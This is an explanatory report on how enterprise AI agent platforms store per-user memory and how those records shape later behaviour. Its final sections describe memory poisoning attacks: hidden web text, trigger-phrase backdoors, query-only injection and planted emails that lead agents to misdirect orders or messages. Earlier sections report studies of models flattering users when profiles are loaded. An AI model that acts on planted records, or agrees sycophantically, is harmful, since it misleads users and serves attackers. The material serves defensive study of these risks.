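# Per-User Memory in Enterprise AI Agent Platforms: Access Control, Data Segregation and How Stored Records Change Later Behaviour

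## What agent platforms store about each user and how it reaches the agent

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools and take several steps towards a goal. Many companies run their agents on an agent platform, a hosted service that supplies storage, login handling and logs. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic each offer one with a memory feature that saves information about a user during one conversation and gives it back to the agent in later ones. Google's version, Memory Bank, had become generally available by July 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls*). AT&T uses it so that its sales agents can pick up a conversation with a customer after a gap. Microsoft still labels its memory feature a preview, and Anthropic labels its own a beta.

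Talking to a model does not change it, so anything it is to know about a particular user has to be in the text it receives. Within one conversation or run, which the platforms call a session, the software sends the earlier messages along with each new one, so the agent appears to remember them. That text goes away when the session ends. Under the default in Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the next session starts with a fresh context, without any state the agent had built up. To provide continuity, a platform has to save information in a memory store (a database or set of files that outlives the session) and put it back into the model's input later. One stored item, such as a fact or a preference, is a memory record.

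In an invented example, a software firm builds a purchasing assistant on one agent platform and sells it to two companies, Company A and Company B. Their employees ask it to find products, compare quotes and place orders. Ruth buys laboratory supplies for Company A, and Omar does the same job at Company B. Both buy from a supplier called Carrow, at prices their companies negotiated separately. Company A and Company B are tenants, meaning customer organisations that share a platform and must not see each other's data. A principal is the person, service or agent that an access rule recognises as the caller. Ruth is a principal when she logs in, and so is the assistant's own service account. A scope is a label on a record, such as a user ID, that shows whose record it is and limits what a search can return.

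### The path of one record

On a Monday, Ruth asks the assistant for twenty boxes of nitrile gloves from Carrow and adds that the laboratory can take deliveries only on Tuesdays. The platform logs the exchange. In AgentCore Memory, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) memory service, each logged item is an event with a timestamp, a session ID and an "actor" ID for whoever is interacting with the agent. Events are immutable, according to AWS's *How it works*.

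Next, a model reads the log and extracts what looks worth keeping, here perhaps that Ruth prefers Carrow for gloves and that deliveries must come on Tuesdays. The vendors steer this step with topics or written instructions. Google Cloud's *Generate memories* lists four default topics: personal information, preferences, key events and outcomes of the conversation, and explicit requests to remember or forget something. Preferences may be "stated or implied". The default AWS prompt for preferences also separates explicit from implicit ones, and allows an inference only from a strong signal such as a repeated request. In its example, a user keeps asking about Italian restaurants and the record reads "Likely enjoys Italian cuisine". The model must judge whether Ruth's single request for Carrow counts as a preference, and the prompt guides that judgement but does not guarantee it.

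The material the model reads at this stage also varies. AWS restricts its fact and preference strategies to messages from the user and the assistant, and tells the model to extract only from the user's messages, using the assistant's as context. For its episodic strategy, which records how a whole task went, AWS recommends including the results of tool calls. Google ignores tool calls and their results but does read files and images in the conversation. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports direct ingestion to long-term memory* (2026) announced a way for developers to send activity logs or system events straight to extraction, without storing them as events. If Company A sent in its purchasing log this way, Ruth's memory could include records about orders she had never discussed with the assistant.

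Consolidation then compares the new information with existing records. The AWS preference prompt lets the model add a record, update an old one or skip the item, and tells it to skip one-time events, temporary states and overly speculative items. Google's equivalent reports each affected record as created, updated or deleted. Google and AWS handle contradictions differently. Suppose that in March Ruth mentions that deliveries have moved from Tuesdays to Thursdays. Google designed Memory Bank to delete a record that new information contradicts. The AWS prompt for facts has the model add the contradicting fact as a separate record, so the store may hold both days, which a later step must sort out by date. Microsoft describes a process that resolves conflicting facts, but warns that consolidation varies by type of memory and might change during the preview.

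The platform files what remains under a scope. By default, Google uses the user ID from the session as the scope. In AWS the scope is a path called a namespace. AWS's *Memory organization in AgentCore Memory* describes namespaces that cover a single session, one actor across all sessions, or everything that one strategy has extracted from every actor. The developer's choice determines whether a record about Ruth's deliveries is stored only with her other records or together with other people's. Separate access rules determine who may read or write a given scope. Microsoft allows at most 100 scopes in one memory store, so a client with several hundred buyers would need more than one store to give each buyer a scope.

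Microsoft's *Powering Memory in Foundry Agent Service, with Azure Cosmos DB* (2026) demonstrates how memory tied to a user ID carries over between sessions. Theo tells the agent that his favourite colour is vermilion, then asks for it in a new conversation, which has a new session ID but the same user ID, and the agent recalls it. Casey asks the same question under another user ID, and the agent should not recall a colour. The demonstration shows the intended behaviour and lets visitors pick a user name from a list. For production systems, Microsoft advises deriving the user ID from an authenticated identity and adding the tenant where needed.

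Two weeks later Ruth opens a new session and asks for "the usual gloves". The software now selects records to add to the model's input. It can load everything in Ruth's scope or run a similarity search, which turns the request and each record into a list of numbers representing its meaning and returns the records whose numbers are closest to the request's. In Google Cloud's *Fetch memories*, the search considers only records with exactly the same scope as the request and returns three by default. If Ruth's store holds four records about gloves and the one with the delivery day ranks fourth, the default search leaves it out of the model's input.

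Stored facts are inserted into the agent's input as plain text. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank API quickstart* prints a line introducing information about the user, followed by one bullet for each record. Google suggests putting this block in the system instructions, where developers set the agent's behaviour. Each bullet contains only the text of the fact. It omits the creation time, which Memory Bank stores for every record, and doesn't show which session the fact came from or whether the user stated it. Memory Bank also writes facts in the first person by default, so an inference from a single order could reach the model as "I prefer Carrow for gloves", worded as if Ruth had typed it herself.

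In the last step, the model reads Ruth's request together with the bullets and calls the ordering tool with the values twenty boxes, Carrow and Tuesday. Microsoft's *Create and use memory in Foundry Agent Service (preview)* gives a smaller example of the same sequence. A user mentions liking dark roast coffee and, in a later conversation, asks the agent to order "my usual coffee". The second request doesn't identify the coffee, so the agent has to get that from the stored record.

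### Profiles, summaries and procedures

Records differ in what they hold and when the software loads them. Microsoft distinguishes three kinds, and these categories also describe the other platforms reasonably well.

| Kind of record | What it holds | Example for the purchasing assistant | When Microsoft advises loading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User profile | Lasting preferences and personal context | Ruth works in laboratory supplies and wants prices in euros | Near the start of each conversation |
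| Chat summary | A condensed account of an earlier conversation | Ruth compared two centrifuges and put off the decision | At each turn, by search on the current messages |
| Procedure | A routine inferred from earlier tasks | For chemicals, check the safety sheet before ordering | When the user asks for a task of that kind |

When a record reaches the agent depends on its content. A preference for prices in euros is relevant to almost any request, so the agent can have it from the first message. The centrifuge discussion matters only if Ruth returns to the subject, so a search based on the current messages retrieves it only then.

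Procedures are the newest of the three kinds of record at Microsoft. Microsoft's *Making agent memory more reliable, transparent, and production-ready* (2026) describes each one as having a "when to use" part, which gives the task and its preconditions, and a "what to do" part, which gives ordered steps, required checks and the tools to use. The system derives procedures by auditing records of the agent's past runs. When a similar task comes up, it adds the procedure to the model's input to guide each step. A procedure is closer to a work instruction than to a fact about a user, such as Ruth's delivery day, but both reach the agent the same way.

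AWS's episodic memory strategy breaks a completed task into situation, intent, assessment, justification and reflection, then draws broader lessons from many such episodes. AWS cautions that these lessons can span several actors and suggests limiting them to one actor where privacy is a concern.

### How a question about careers became a job status

Profiles can also have fixed fields, like a form. In Google Cloud's *Memory Profiles*, the developer defines the fields and a model fills them in from conversations. The five fields in Google's example are name, technical stack, primary goal, expertise level and `job_status`, which must be unemployed, part-time, full-time or student.

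The user first asks for help building an agent with ADK, Google's Agent Development Kit. Memory Bank writes "ADK" into the technical stack and leaves the other fields empty. Later the user asks, "Do you have any career recommendations for students that specialize in Python?" Memory Bank then changes the technical stack to "ADK, Python" and sets `job_status` to "student".

Google presents this as the feature working properly and says the user indicated that they are a student. The sentence does not quite establish that, since a teacher, parent or careers adviser could ask the same question in the same words. The user also did not ask the platform to save anything. Because `job_status` was empty, the platform had no older value to compare with the new one, so it skipped consolidation and wrote the extracted value straight into the profile.

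An application that loads the profile receives only the value "student", without the question behind it. The revision history keeps the conversation only as the model's paraphrase, and the developer has to request that history separately. In Google's example, the paraphrase for the Python entry is that the user "indicated that they have expertise in Python when asking about career options". The user had asked about students who specialise in Python, so the paraphrase is stronger than what the user said.

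Google keeps one profile for each set of fields and each scope, and treats it as the source of truth. A similar profile for the purchasing assistant might have a field for the buyer's role. If Ruth asked how department heads approve orders above a certain sum, a model working the same way could enter "department head" as her role, and every later session would begin with that entry.

### Background extraction and files that the agent edits

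Amazon, Google and Microsoft normally run extraction after the user's turn. Microsoft schedules an update after each response but completes it only once the conversation has been quiet for a set time, five minutes by default. Google advises running the process in the background in production, because the agent seldom needs the result at once and waiting would slow the reply. Ruth saw the order confirmation, but she had probably closed the window before the line about preferring Carrow was stored, and she will not see that line unless the software firm builds a screen that shows it. However, Google lets developers wait for the result so that they can inspect it or notify the user, and Microsoft immediately applies a direct request to remember or forget something.

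In Anthropic's design, a memory store is a collection of text documents that the platform attaches to the session as a directory. The agent reads and edits them with the same tools it uses for other files. The platform adds a short note to the system prompt with the directory's location, its description and whether the agent may write to it. The documents themselves enter the model's input only when the agent opens them, so a user's stored preference has no effect in a session where the agent does not open the document that contains it. Developers can add an instruction to check the store before starting any task.

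A session can have up to eight stores attached. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a read-only store for the whole organisation alongside a store for each user, which the agent can change. Company A's purchasing rules would suit the organisation's store, and Ruth's delivery days would suit her own.

Under this arrangement the agent writes the record during the task, and the edit appears in the session's event log beside the order that prompted it. This makes the two easier to review together than when a separate process writes the record minutes later, though there may be nobody reading the log if the agent runs unattended. The agent also has the whole task in its context when it writes, including any supplier pages it has opened. That exposes the record to prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that the model treats as an instruction.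 Background extraction is also exposed if such text reaches the log it reads. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* uses the term memory poisoning for false information getting into the store.

Some vendors use elements of both designs. Google also lets an agent write records directly, and Microsoft has added file-based memory to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Anthropic has an optional background job, still a research preview. In Anthropic's *Dreams*, a model reads an existing store and up to 100 past session transcripts, then produces a reorganised copy that merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds new observations. The job can take from minutes to a few hours. It leaves the original store unchanged, and later sessions use the copy only if a developer attaches it, so there is time to review it first.

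## How ordinary stored records change what an agent does

A stored record can change an agent's behaviour without an attacker or a software fault. In its security guidance, Microsoft describes persistent memory as "a configuration layer for the AI system", since a saved record can affect which tools the agent picks, what it refuses and how it reasons in later sessions. Companies usually put someone in charge of configuration and review changes to it. But a model wrote the line about Ruth preferring Carrow, and unless the software firm builds a review step, the agent will act on it before anyone has read it.

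The record has this effect because the model receives it in the same text as the developer's instructions and Ruth's request, often as a bullet with no date or source. Microsoft tells developers to treat memory as "candidate context, not authoritative truth", but without a date or source, the model has no basis for judging whether the record is reliable.

Models also tend to copy what they retrieve. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that saved each task with their own solution and looked up the most similar past tasks before starting a new one. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one classified network attacks. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the new solution resembled the old one. The researchers call this experience-following,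 and it helps or harms depending on whether the stored solution is right. They ran most of their tests on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, but also saw the effect with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Their records were worked examples, which are closer to Microsoft's procedures than to a line about Ruth's delivery day.

### What stored experience improves

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether memory helps an agent by running the same 204 tasks, across 26 scenarios, with and without it. Early tasks gave the agent something worth saving, such as a preference, a workflow or a correction. The software then wiped the conversation, and later tasks required the saved information without repeating it. All seven models tested in one agent framework, Hermes, did better with memory on. Their average gains ranged from 0.13 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, with GPT-5.4 rising from 0.51 to 0.75.

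The gains were largest for simple facts and preferences (0.23 to 0.37) and smallest, for some models, on multi-step procedures (0.03 to 0.19). The effect of memory also depended on the surrounding software. When Xue and colleagues ran one model, MiniMax-M2.7, in four existing frameworks, three gained about 0.13 from memory, while the fourth, Agent-Zero, scored 0.08 lower with memory than without it. The scenarios are synthetic, but the result is a good reason for the software firm to keep a memory-free version of the purchasing assistant for comparison.

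Microsoft built its own test around business procedures, arguing that support agents usually fail by getting a procedure wrong rather than by forgetting a fact. *Introducing STATE-Bench* (2026) describes 450 tasks in customer support, travel and shopping. Each has a database, a simulated customer and a definition of success, which for many tasks is the correct final state of the database. The agent attempts every task five times, and a measure called pass^5 gives the share of tasks it completes all five times. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt would pass all five only about a third of the time. Without memory, GPT-5.1 completed fewer than half of the tasks reliably, and in travel it succeeded on all five attempts for only about 30% of tasks.

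Microsoft reports that turning on procedural memory improved scores by about 5% on STATE-Bench and on Tau-Bench, another test of agents that use tools. Microsoft doesn't say whether this means 5 percentage points or 5% of the earlier score. The gain is modest either way, and Microsoft was measuring its own product.

The customer figures in Anthropic's announcement are far larger. The online retailer Rakuten reports 97% fewer first-pass errors, 27% lower cost and 34% lower latency from agents that use memory, and Wisedocs, which verifies documents, reports a 30% speed-up. These figures are vendor-reported, and the announcement doesn't define a first-pass error, state how many tasks the customers counted or describe what they compared against, so readers can't compare the 97% with Microsoft's 5%.

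Most tests also cover only one kind of memory at a time, but an order from Ruth may need both her delivery day and the company's routine for chemicals. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a system with separate stores for personal facts and procedures completed 84.6% of the tasks that needed only one kind of record and 77.9% of those that needed both.

### Mistakes that return as lessons

Suppose Ruth ordered gloves from Carrow only because her usual supplier had run out. The record "I prefer Carrow for gloves" is then a wrong inference. When she next asks for gloves without naming a supplier, the assistant orders from Carrow again. The log now contains two Carrow orders, which seem to be stronger evidence that she prefers Carrow, even though the assistant chose the supplier for the second.

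Xiong and colleagues measured how much damage such records can do by giving each agent a starting set of examples and varying what it added.

| What the agent added to its memory | Health records (accuracy) | Driving (success rate) | Network attacks (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
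| Runs that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the three agents did clearly worse when they stored every run than when they stored nothing new. Storing only correct runs helped all three, so the problem was what the agents kept. Using a model to judge the runs was less reliable, since the driving agent still did worse than with its starting set alone. In a further test of that agent, the researchers kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the stored solutions with correct ones. Performance improved at once, and when the agent stored every run, the gap between it and this error-free version widened with more runs. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, so the comparison between rows is more informative than the scores themselves.

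*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a related effect in newer models, a loop called error reproduction. A faulty stored rule shapes what the agent does, the record of that work goes into memory, and a model then derives the same faulty rule from that record. Deleting the original rule doesn't stop the loop, because records of the runs it influenced are still in memory.

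A smaller experiment tested whether storing guidance does harm. Agents wrote guidance for each task from past runs, then either saved it for later tasks or discarded it after use and kept only the runs. Agents that discarded the guidance did better in all four comparisons. In WebShop, a simulated online shop and the test closest to purchasing, Llama-4-Scout succeeded on 46.3% of tasks when it discarded the guidance and 34.0% when it kept it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next the figures were 54.0% and 47.3%. Stored rules were still better than no memory. Across nine combinations of model and test, agents that retrieved stored rules averaged 49.0%, while a plain agent without memory averaged about 41%.

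The evidence for the loop is weaker than the evidence for the drop in performance. The links Wang and colleagues found between earlier and later rules fit their explanation but don't prove that one caused the other. They didn't test any vendor's product, but Microsoft's procedures and the lessons in AWS's episodic memory are also inferred guidance that stays in the store, which was the weaker of the two designs in the study.

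### Facts that go out of date

A record can be right when a model writes it and wrong a month later. If Ruth announces that deliveries have moved from Tuesdays to Thursdays, her statement explicitly contradicts the record. But people often mention a change only indirectly. Ruth might say that the laboratory now shares a loading bay with another department, which has it on Tuesdays, and never mention her own delivery day.

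*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios of this kind. In one, a user cycles to work and later reports a broken leg, without ever saying that the cycling has stopped. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 15.7%. Where the old and new statements concerned the same thing, such as the user's home city, Gemini recognised the old fact as outdated 92% of the time when asked directly, but rejected it only 30% of the time when the question took it for granted. Ruth would be asking directly if she said "Do we still get deliveries on Tuesdays?", but people placing orders are more likely to say something like "Can you add this to the usual Tuesday delivery?", which takes the old schedule for granted. Stronger models released since then may do better.

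Adding a memory system did not solve the problem. Chao and colleagues tested five existing systems on GPT-4o-mini, and only LightMem clearly beat the model working from the conversation history alone, scoring 17.8% against 8.7%. When new information arrived, LightMem found the matching old record in 60.5% of cases but judged only 3.3% of those records to need an update, so old and new facts stayed in the store together.

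The agent's answer also depends on details that a developer might regard as formatting, such as the order of the records and whether the year appears beside them. *StaleBench* (2026) compared two memory set-ups that returned the same record in first place for every question. When the model could not see the dates of the records, the set-ups' answers still scored 29.5 and 65.6 points apart. Putting the current fact first is therefore not enough if an outdated one follows it. The AWS prompt for facts can leave both of Ruth's delivery days in the store, and Google's sample code prints records without dates, so a developer who used both would recreate the conditions of that test.

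Correcting stored records doesn't always change the agent's behaviour either. In the logs of the Hermes framework, Xue and colleagues often found that the agent had noted a correction in one session but read an older file in the next. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) reports a repair step that carries the updated fact into the agent's draft answer. This step raised the score on a strict version of the STALE test from 0.686 to 0.736 but did not improve results on a harder set of cases.

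### Preferences that turn into rules

Company A requires a second quote for any order above 500 euros. Ruth's stored preference for the supplier Carrow should settle the choice between two similar quotes. An assistant that treats the preference as a standing instruction will go straight to Carrow and may never ask another supplier for a quote.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes agents treating one remembered item as the user's default goal and applying a user's preference to other people. For example, if Ruth once mentioned that she avoids latex and later orders gloves for a colleague's team, the assistant could leave out latex products that the team wanted, without being asked to.

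Personal facts can also affect answers to requests they have no bearing on. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a question and a short list of remembered facts. In 200 cases, the facts came from an unrelated part of the user's life, yet they distorted at least one of the median model's three attempts in 53% of cases. GPT-5.2 did best at 4%, and a version of Qwen3 did worst at 91%. Replacing the memories with ones from other cases cut failures by a factor of between 2 and 12, so the particular facts caused most of the failures. In another 200 cases, a stored belief or trait could lead the model to agree with the user on a question that called for an objective answer, and the median failure rate was about 97%.

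Those rates are not estimates for everyday use, because the researchers ran an automated search for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They also did not test agents that use tools. The comparison between models is more useful. Gemini 3 Pro missed a helpful memory in only 4% of the cases where one was needed, but it failed every agreement case. GPT-4o let unrelated facts into its answers in only 13% of cases, but it missed helpful memories in 53%. A vendor's recall score is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will ignore a record when it should.

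In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 American students and summarised each student's history in a memory profile. They then asked models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which, according to a Reddit forum, the person asking had been in the wrong. Without any context, 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers did not suggest that the person was at fault in any way. Adding a profile raised that share by an estimated 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, and GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Full conversation histories had a much smaller effect than profiles on the three models that changed. The researchers suspect that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, contributed more to the increase than the facts in the profile.

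In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before that user's question. They counted only inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement with a claim that called for correction. This rose in every model, by 7 points on average. The rise was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and the effect shrank when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the question. The researchers present this as a stress test, not an estimate of how often it happens in use.

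In the purchasing example, Ruth might ask, "Carrow is still the cheapest for gloves, isn't it?" If her profile lists Carrow as her favourite, the assistant may be more likely to say yes without checking. She could also misremember and say that the assistant has a note exempting Carrow from second quotes. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes questions that test whether a model will confirm a memory that its store doesn't contain. These studies scored written answers, so we are inferring that an agent placing orders would behave the same way.

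### Records that merge wrongly

Consolidation can produce a false record from two true ones. Ruth's store might contain the line "I prefer Carrow for gloves" and a note that a large Carrow order went ahead in April without a second quote because the laboratory had run out of gloves. Both concern Carrow, gloves and Ruth's ordering, so a model consolidating the store could reasonably combine them. If it writes "Carrow needs no second quote for gloves", it drops the emergency and turns one exception into a policy that nobody at Company A ever stated.

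There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. The closest measurements are of the step before any merge, deciding whether two records are about the same thing. *StaleBench* found that memory systems do this with weaker methods than database engineers have used for decades, which lowers their scores for how up to date their results are by tens of points. Xue and colleagues saw the opposite error, in which procedures were split into several near-identical notes, leaving the agent with no single version to open and follow.

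A bad merge is harder to undo than a bad inference, because the merged sentence may replace the notes that would have revealed the mistake. While the April note is in the store, a reader can see that there was an emergency. Once a merge replaces that note, the emergency appears only in the revision history, if the platform keeps one.

### What Ruth could notice

After each order, Ruth sees a confirmation with the product, quantity, supplier, price and delivery day. Only some of these errors would appear in it.

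| Failure | Stored record | What the assistant does | Could Ruth notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong inference | "I prefer Carrow for gloves", from one order when her usual supplier had run out | Orders from Carrow again | Yes, if she reads the supplier's name |
| Stale fact | "Deliveries must come on Tuesdays" | Books a Tuesday delivery | Yes, on the confirmation or when the van arrives |
| Preference read as a rule | "I prefer Carrow for gloves", this time correct | Asks no other supplier for a price | Hardly, because the order looks normal |
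| Wrong merge | "Carrow needs no second quote for gloves" | Skips a check that Company A requires | Not from the confirmation |

A confirmation shows what the assistant did but not the quotes it never requested. Ruth would suspect a problem only if she knew another supplier's price, and getting that price was the assistant's job. An overly agreeable answer is just as hard to spot because it matches what she already believed. She may also miss visible errors, such as a Carrow order that looks sensible to her, and each order she lets through adds to the log that a model will use to infer her preferences.

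Microsoft recommends showing users how memory influenced a response or action. A line on the confirmation saying "Supplier chosen from your saved preferences; no other quotes requested" would let Ruth see the third and fourth failures in the table. Without it, the person most likely to find them is someone in Company A's finance department who compares several months of orders and sees that each glove order has only one quote.

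## How planted records change what an agent does

The record "I prefer Carrow for gloves" came from a model misreading one order, but a rival supplier that wanted Company A's business could try to plant a similar record. In memory poisoning, an attacker causes a platform to save false or hostile content as a memory record. The planted record then affects the agent in later sessions just as an ordinary wrong record does.

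### How poisoning differs from one-off prompt injection

Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to compare glove prices, and it opens the website of Velden, an invented supplier she has never used. Hidden text on the page presents Velden as Company A's approved supplier. In a one-off prompt injection, the model acts on that text in the same session and perhaps orders from Velden. Ruth is at her screen and may notice the unfamiliar name. When the session ends, the text is no longer in the model's input.

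If the assistant edits its own memory files, as in Anthropic's design, it may also write a note that Company A buys its gloves from Velden. Two weeks later, Ruth asks for "the usual gloves", and the assistant reads the note and orders from Velden. It doesn't visit the website in this second session, so a filter on incoming pages won't detect the planted note.

One exposure can also have repeated effects. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email with a false instruction to forward outgoing invoices to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the instruction as a user preference could leak every invoice it sends afterwards.

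*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) breaks the attack into three steps. The attacker must make the agent save something, control what it saves, and get a later session to load the record into the model's input. The save has to succeed only once, whereas an injection that isn't saved has to be in the input every time the attacker wants an effect.

Saving the claim also hides where it came from. The website's statement about Velden was Velden's own advertising, but in the store it sits among Ruth's delivery days and price preferences, and it could reach the model as "I prefer Velden for gloves". In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco security researcher Idan Habler calls this blending of untrusted and trusted data "trust laundering" and considers it very hard to trace.

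The delay between planting a record and its effect also makes attacks harder to detect. University of Calgary researchers simulated 2,614 multi-step attacks on agents with memory, which one of them describes in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*. Some attacks shifted the agent's behaviour slowly, and others waited for a particular later event. Evaluations that looked only at individual steps could miss both kinds until the effects appeared.

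OWASP, a non-profit software security group, includes this attack in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications as ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* illustrates it with a real vulnerability. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the attack as AML.T0080.

### Writing directly to the database

The most demanding route requires permission to write to the store. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, tested this on an agent that drove a simulated car, one that answered general-knowledge questions and one that queried health records. Each agent looked up examples or passages similar to its current task before acting. The researchers added a few harmful examples that were meant to come up when a request contained a short trigger phrase. Other requests were supposed to work as usual.

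Across versions running on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, the search returned only planted examples for 81.2% of the triggered requests on average. The attack achieved its final effect, such as a sudden stop that led to a collision, in 62.6% of cases. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by less than 1% on average, so a routine quality check would probably not have revealed the attack.

The attack worked with only 20 planted records among about 23,000 driving examples, 4 among 10,000 passages and 2 among roughly 700 health-record examples. The researchers report a poisoned share of under 0.1%, which fits the first two agents, but 2 in 700 is nearly 0.3%. When only one record was planted, the search still returned it for 62% of triggered requests.

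The 62.6% may include some ordinary mistakes. In one health-record test, a rival attack filled the search results with planted examples only 9.4% of the time, yet the researchers counted the final effect in 45.8% of cases. The attack behind the 62.6% also relies on two strong assumptions, that the attacker can write to the store and that the trigger phrase appears in a user's request. Velden has only a website, so it can't write to the store or put the phrase in a user's request. A dishonest employee of the software firm could write to the store, as could anyone who stole the password of a service account with write access.

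### Planting records through ordinary requests

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user who can only send requests and read the replies. The targeted agents store past requests together with their own reasoning and later use those records as examples. The attacker's requests lead the agent to produce misleading reasoning, which the agent itself then saves.

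The tested agents handled health records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions, and ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Each attack aimed to redirect requests about one item to another, such as from one patient to a different patient. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced the intended misleading reasoning, and the agents followed that reasoning in 76.8% of other users' later requests about the targeted item.

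The attack worked on 57% of requests when the target was a patient number and on 90% when it was a medication. In the simulated shop, the test closest to purchasing, it diverted 77.4% of requests on GPT-4 and 98.9% on GPT-4o, sending shoppers to a product the attacker wanted to promote instead of the one they asked for. The shop agents' performance on other products changed by less than 2 points on average.

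MINJA assumes that all users share one memory. If the purchasing assistant searches only Ruth's records, nothing Omar types can reach her. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could take over an account, but that requires a different kind of break-in. The assumption is more realistic for procedures and for lessons like those in AWS's episodic memory, which may draw on many people's sessions.

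### A second look at the health-record attack

Dong and colleagues started their health-record agent with only four records in memory. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a similar agent, varying what its memory contained and how many records it retrieved for each request. They tried 50 versions of the attack on one pair of patients, first with an empty memory and then with six correct records, two of which concerned the targeted patient.

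| Records already in the store | Records retrieved per request | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six correct ones | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six correct ones | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six correct ones | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six correct records made the attack fail most of the time because they took up places in the search results. Retrieving more records let the planted ones back in. In the last two rows, the attacker also sent four requests instead of two, but the researchers found this alone had no significant effect.

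Llama's result was zero even though it had accepted nearly all the misleading requests. The resulting records stayed in memory without affecting the answer, so a developer who later raised the retrieval limit to improve the agent's recall could activate them.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very hard to carry out on a hospital system with millions of records. Their test was much smaller, with one question, one pair of patients and two older models. The agent in the test searched for records by similar spelling instead of similar meaning.

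Dong and colleagues had also added harmless requests. As the number rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate against patient numbers fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but in the shop it stayed close to 98%. The protection seems to depend on whether the store contains correct records that closely resemble the user's request. Ruth has ordered gloves many times, so the store would hold many correct records similar to a planted note about gloves. There might be none for a centrifuge, which she buys once in ten years.

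### Emails, documents and web pages

An outsider without an account can still put text where the agent will read it. Dash and colleagues identify four ways in which that text can end up in memory:

- The agent obeys text that asks it to save something.
- The agent has a standing instruction to keep useful information and judges that the text qualifies.
- The software condenses a long conversation into a stored summary, which may include outside text.
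- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, including any step that came from outside.

A planted procedure can do more damage than a planted fact because the agent carries it out step by step. Some frameworks also revise a procedure after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as sound. If Velden's web page had added a step to the routine for ordering chemicals, each successful order would make that step look better established.

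To measure the risk, Dash and colleagues wrote 3,240 test cases covering work such as email, calendars, files and web browsing. They ran the tests on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. After each task, another model checked whether the planted content had reached memory. If it had, they started a new session with a related request to test whether the agent acted on it.

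OpenClaw saved the planted content in 34% of cases and acted on it in 17% of those. Hermes saved it in 67% and acted on it in 65% of those. The complete attack, in which the agent both saved the content and acted on it, succeeded in about 5% of cases for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results. The gap in saving was widest for false facts that contained no instruction, such as an invented company policy. OpenClaw saved 8% of them and Hermes saved 65%.

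Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to how the agents handle memory. Hermes has looser rules about what to save and places its stored memory in the system prompt at the start of each session. OpenClaw saves less and retrieves records only when it calls a search tool. Tests by Xue and colleagues showed that the Hermes approach has benefits, but the same settings that help an agent remember useful things also make it easier to poison.

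The experiment supports that trade-off but doesn't isolate its cause, because OpenClaw and Hermes differ in other ways and the researchers didn't change one setting at a time. The health-record test did vary retrieval, and more retrieval also helped the attacker there. For email, Slack and web tasks, Dash and colleagues also gave the agent the planted text labelled as untrusted, so an agent that fetched the text itself might be less cautious.

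Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested a more realistic office setting. Their assistant handled email and calendar invitations, and its memory already held five days of simulated work. In one scenario, an email falsely reports that a colleague's address has changed. When the user later asks the assistant to write to that colleague, the assistant sends the message to the attacker. Across 16 scenarios, five memory designs and four models, the assistant saved the planted content about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time.

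The researchers also tried a standard one-off injection from an existing benchmark on the same assistants. It failed almost every time against three of the five designs. ExpeL, a design that stores past action plans as examples, followed the injection 92% of the time, though it was the least vulnerable to planted memories, acting on them in 28% to 63% of cases depending on the model. A team that tests only for prompt injection could therefore choose a design that is more vulnerable to planted memories. The comparison favours poisoning, because the researchers adapted the planted messages to the later requests but took the injection unchanged from the benchmark.

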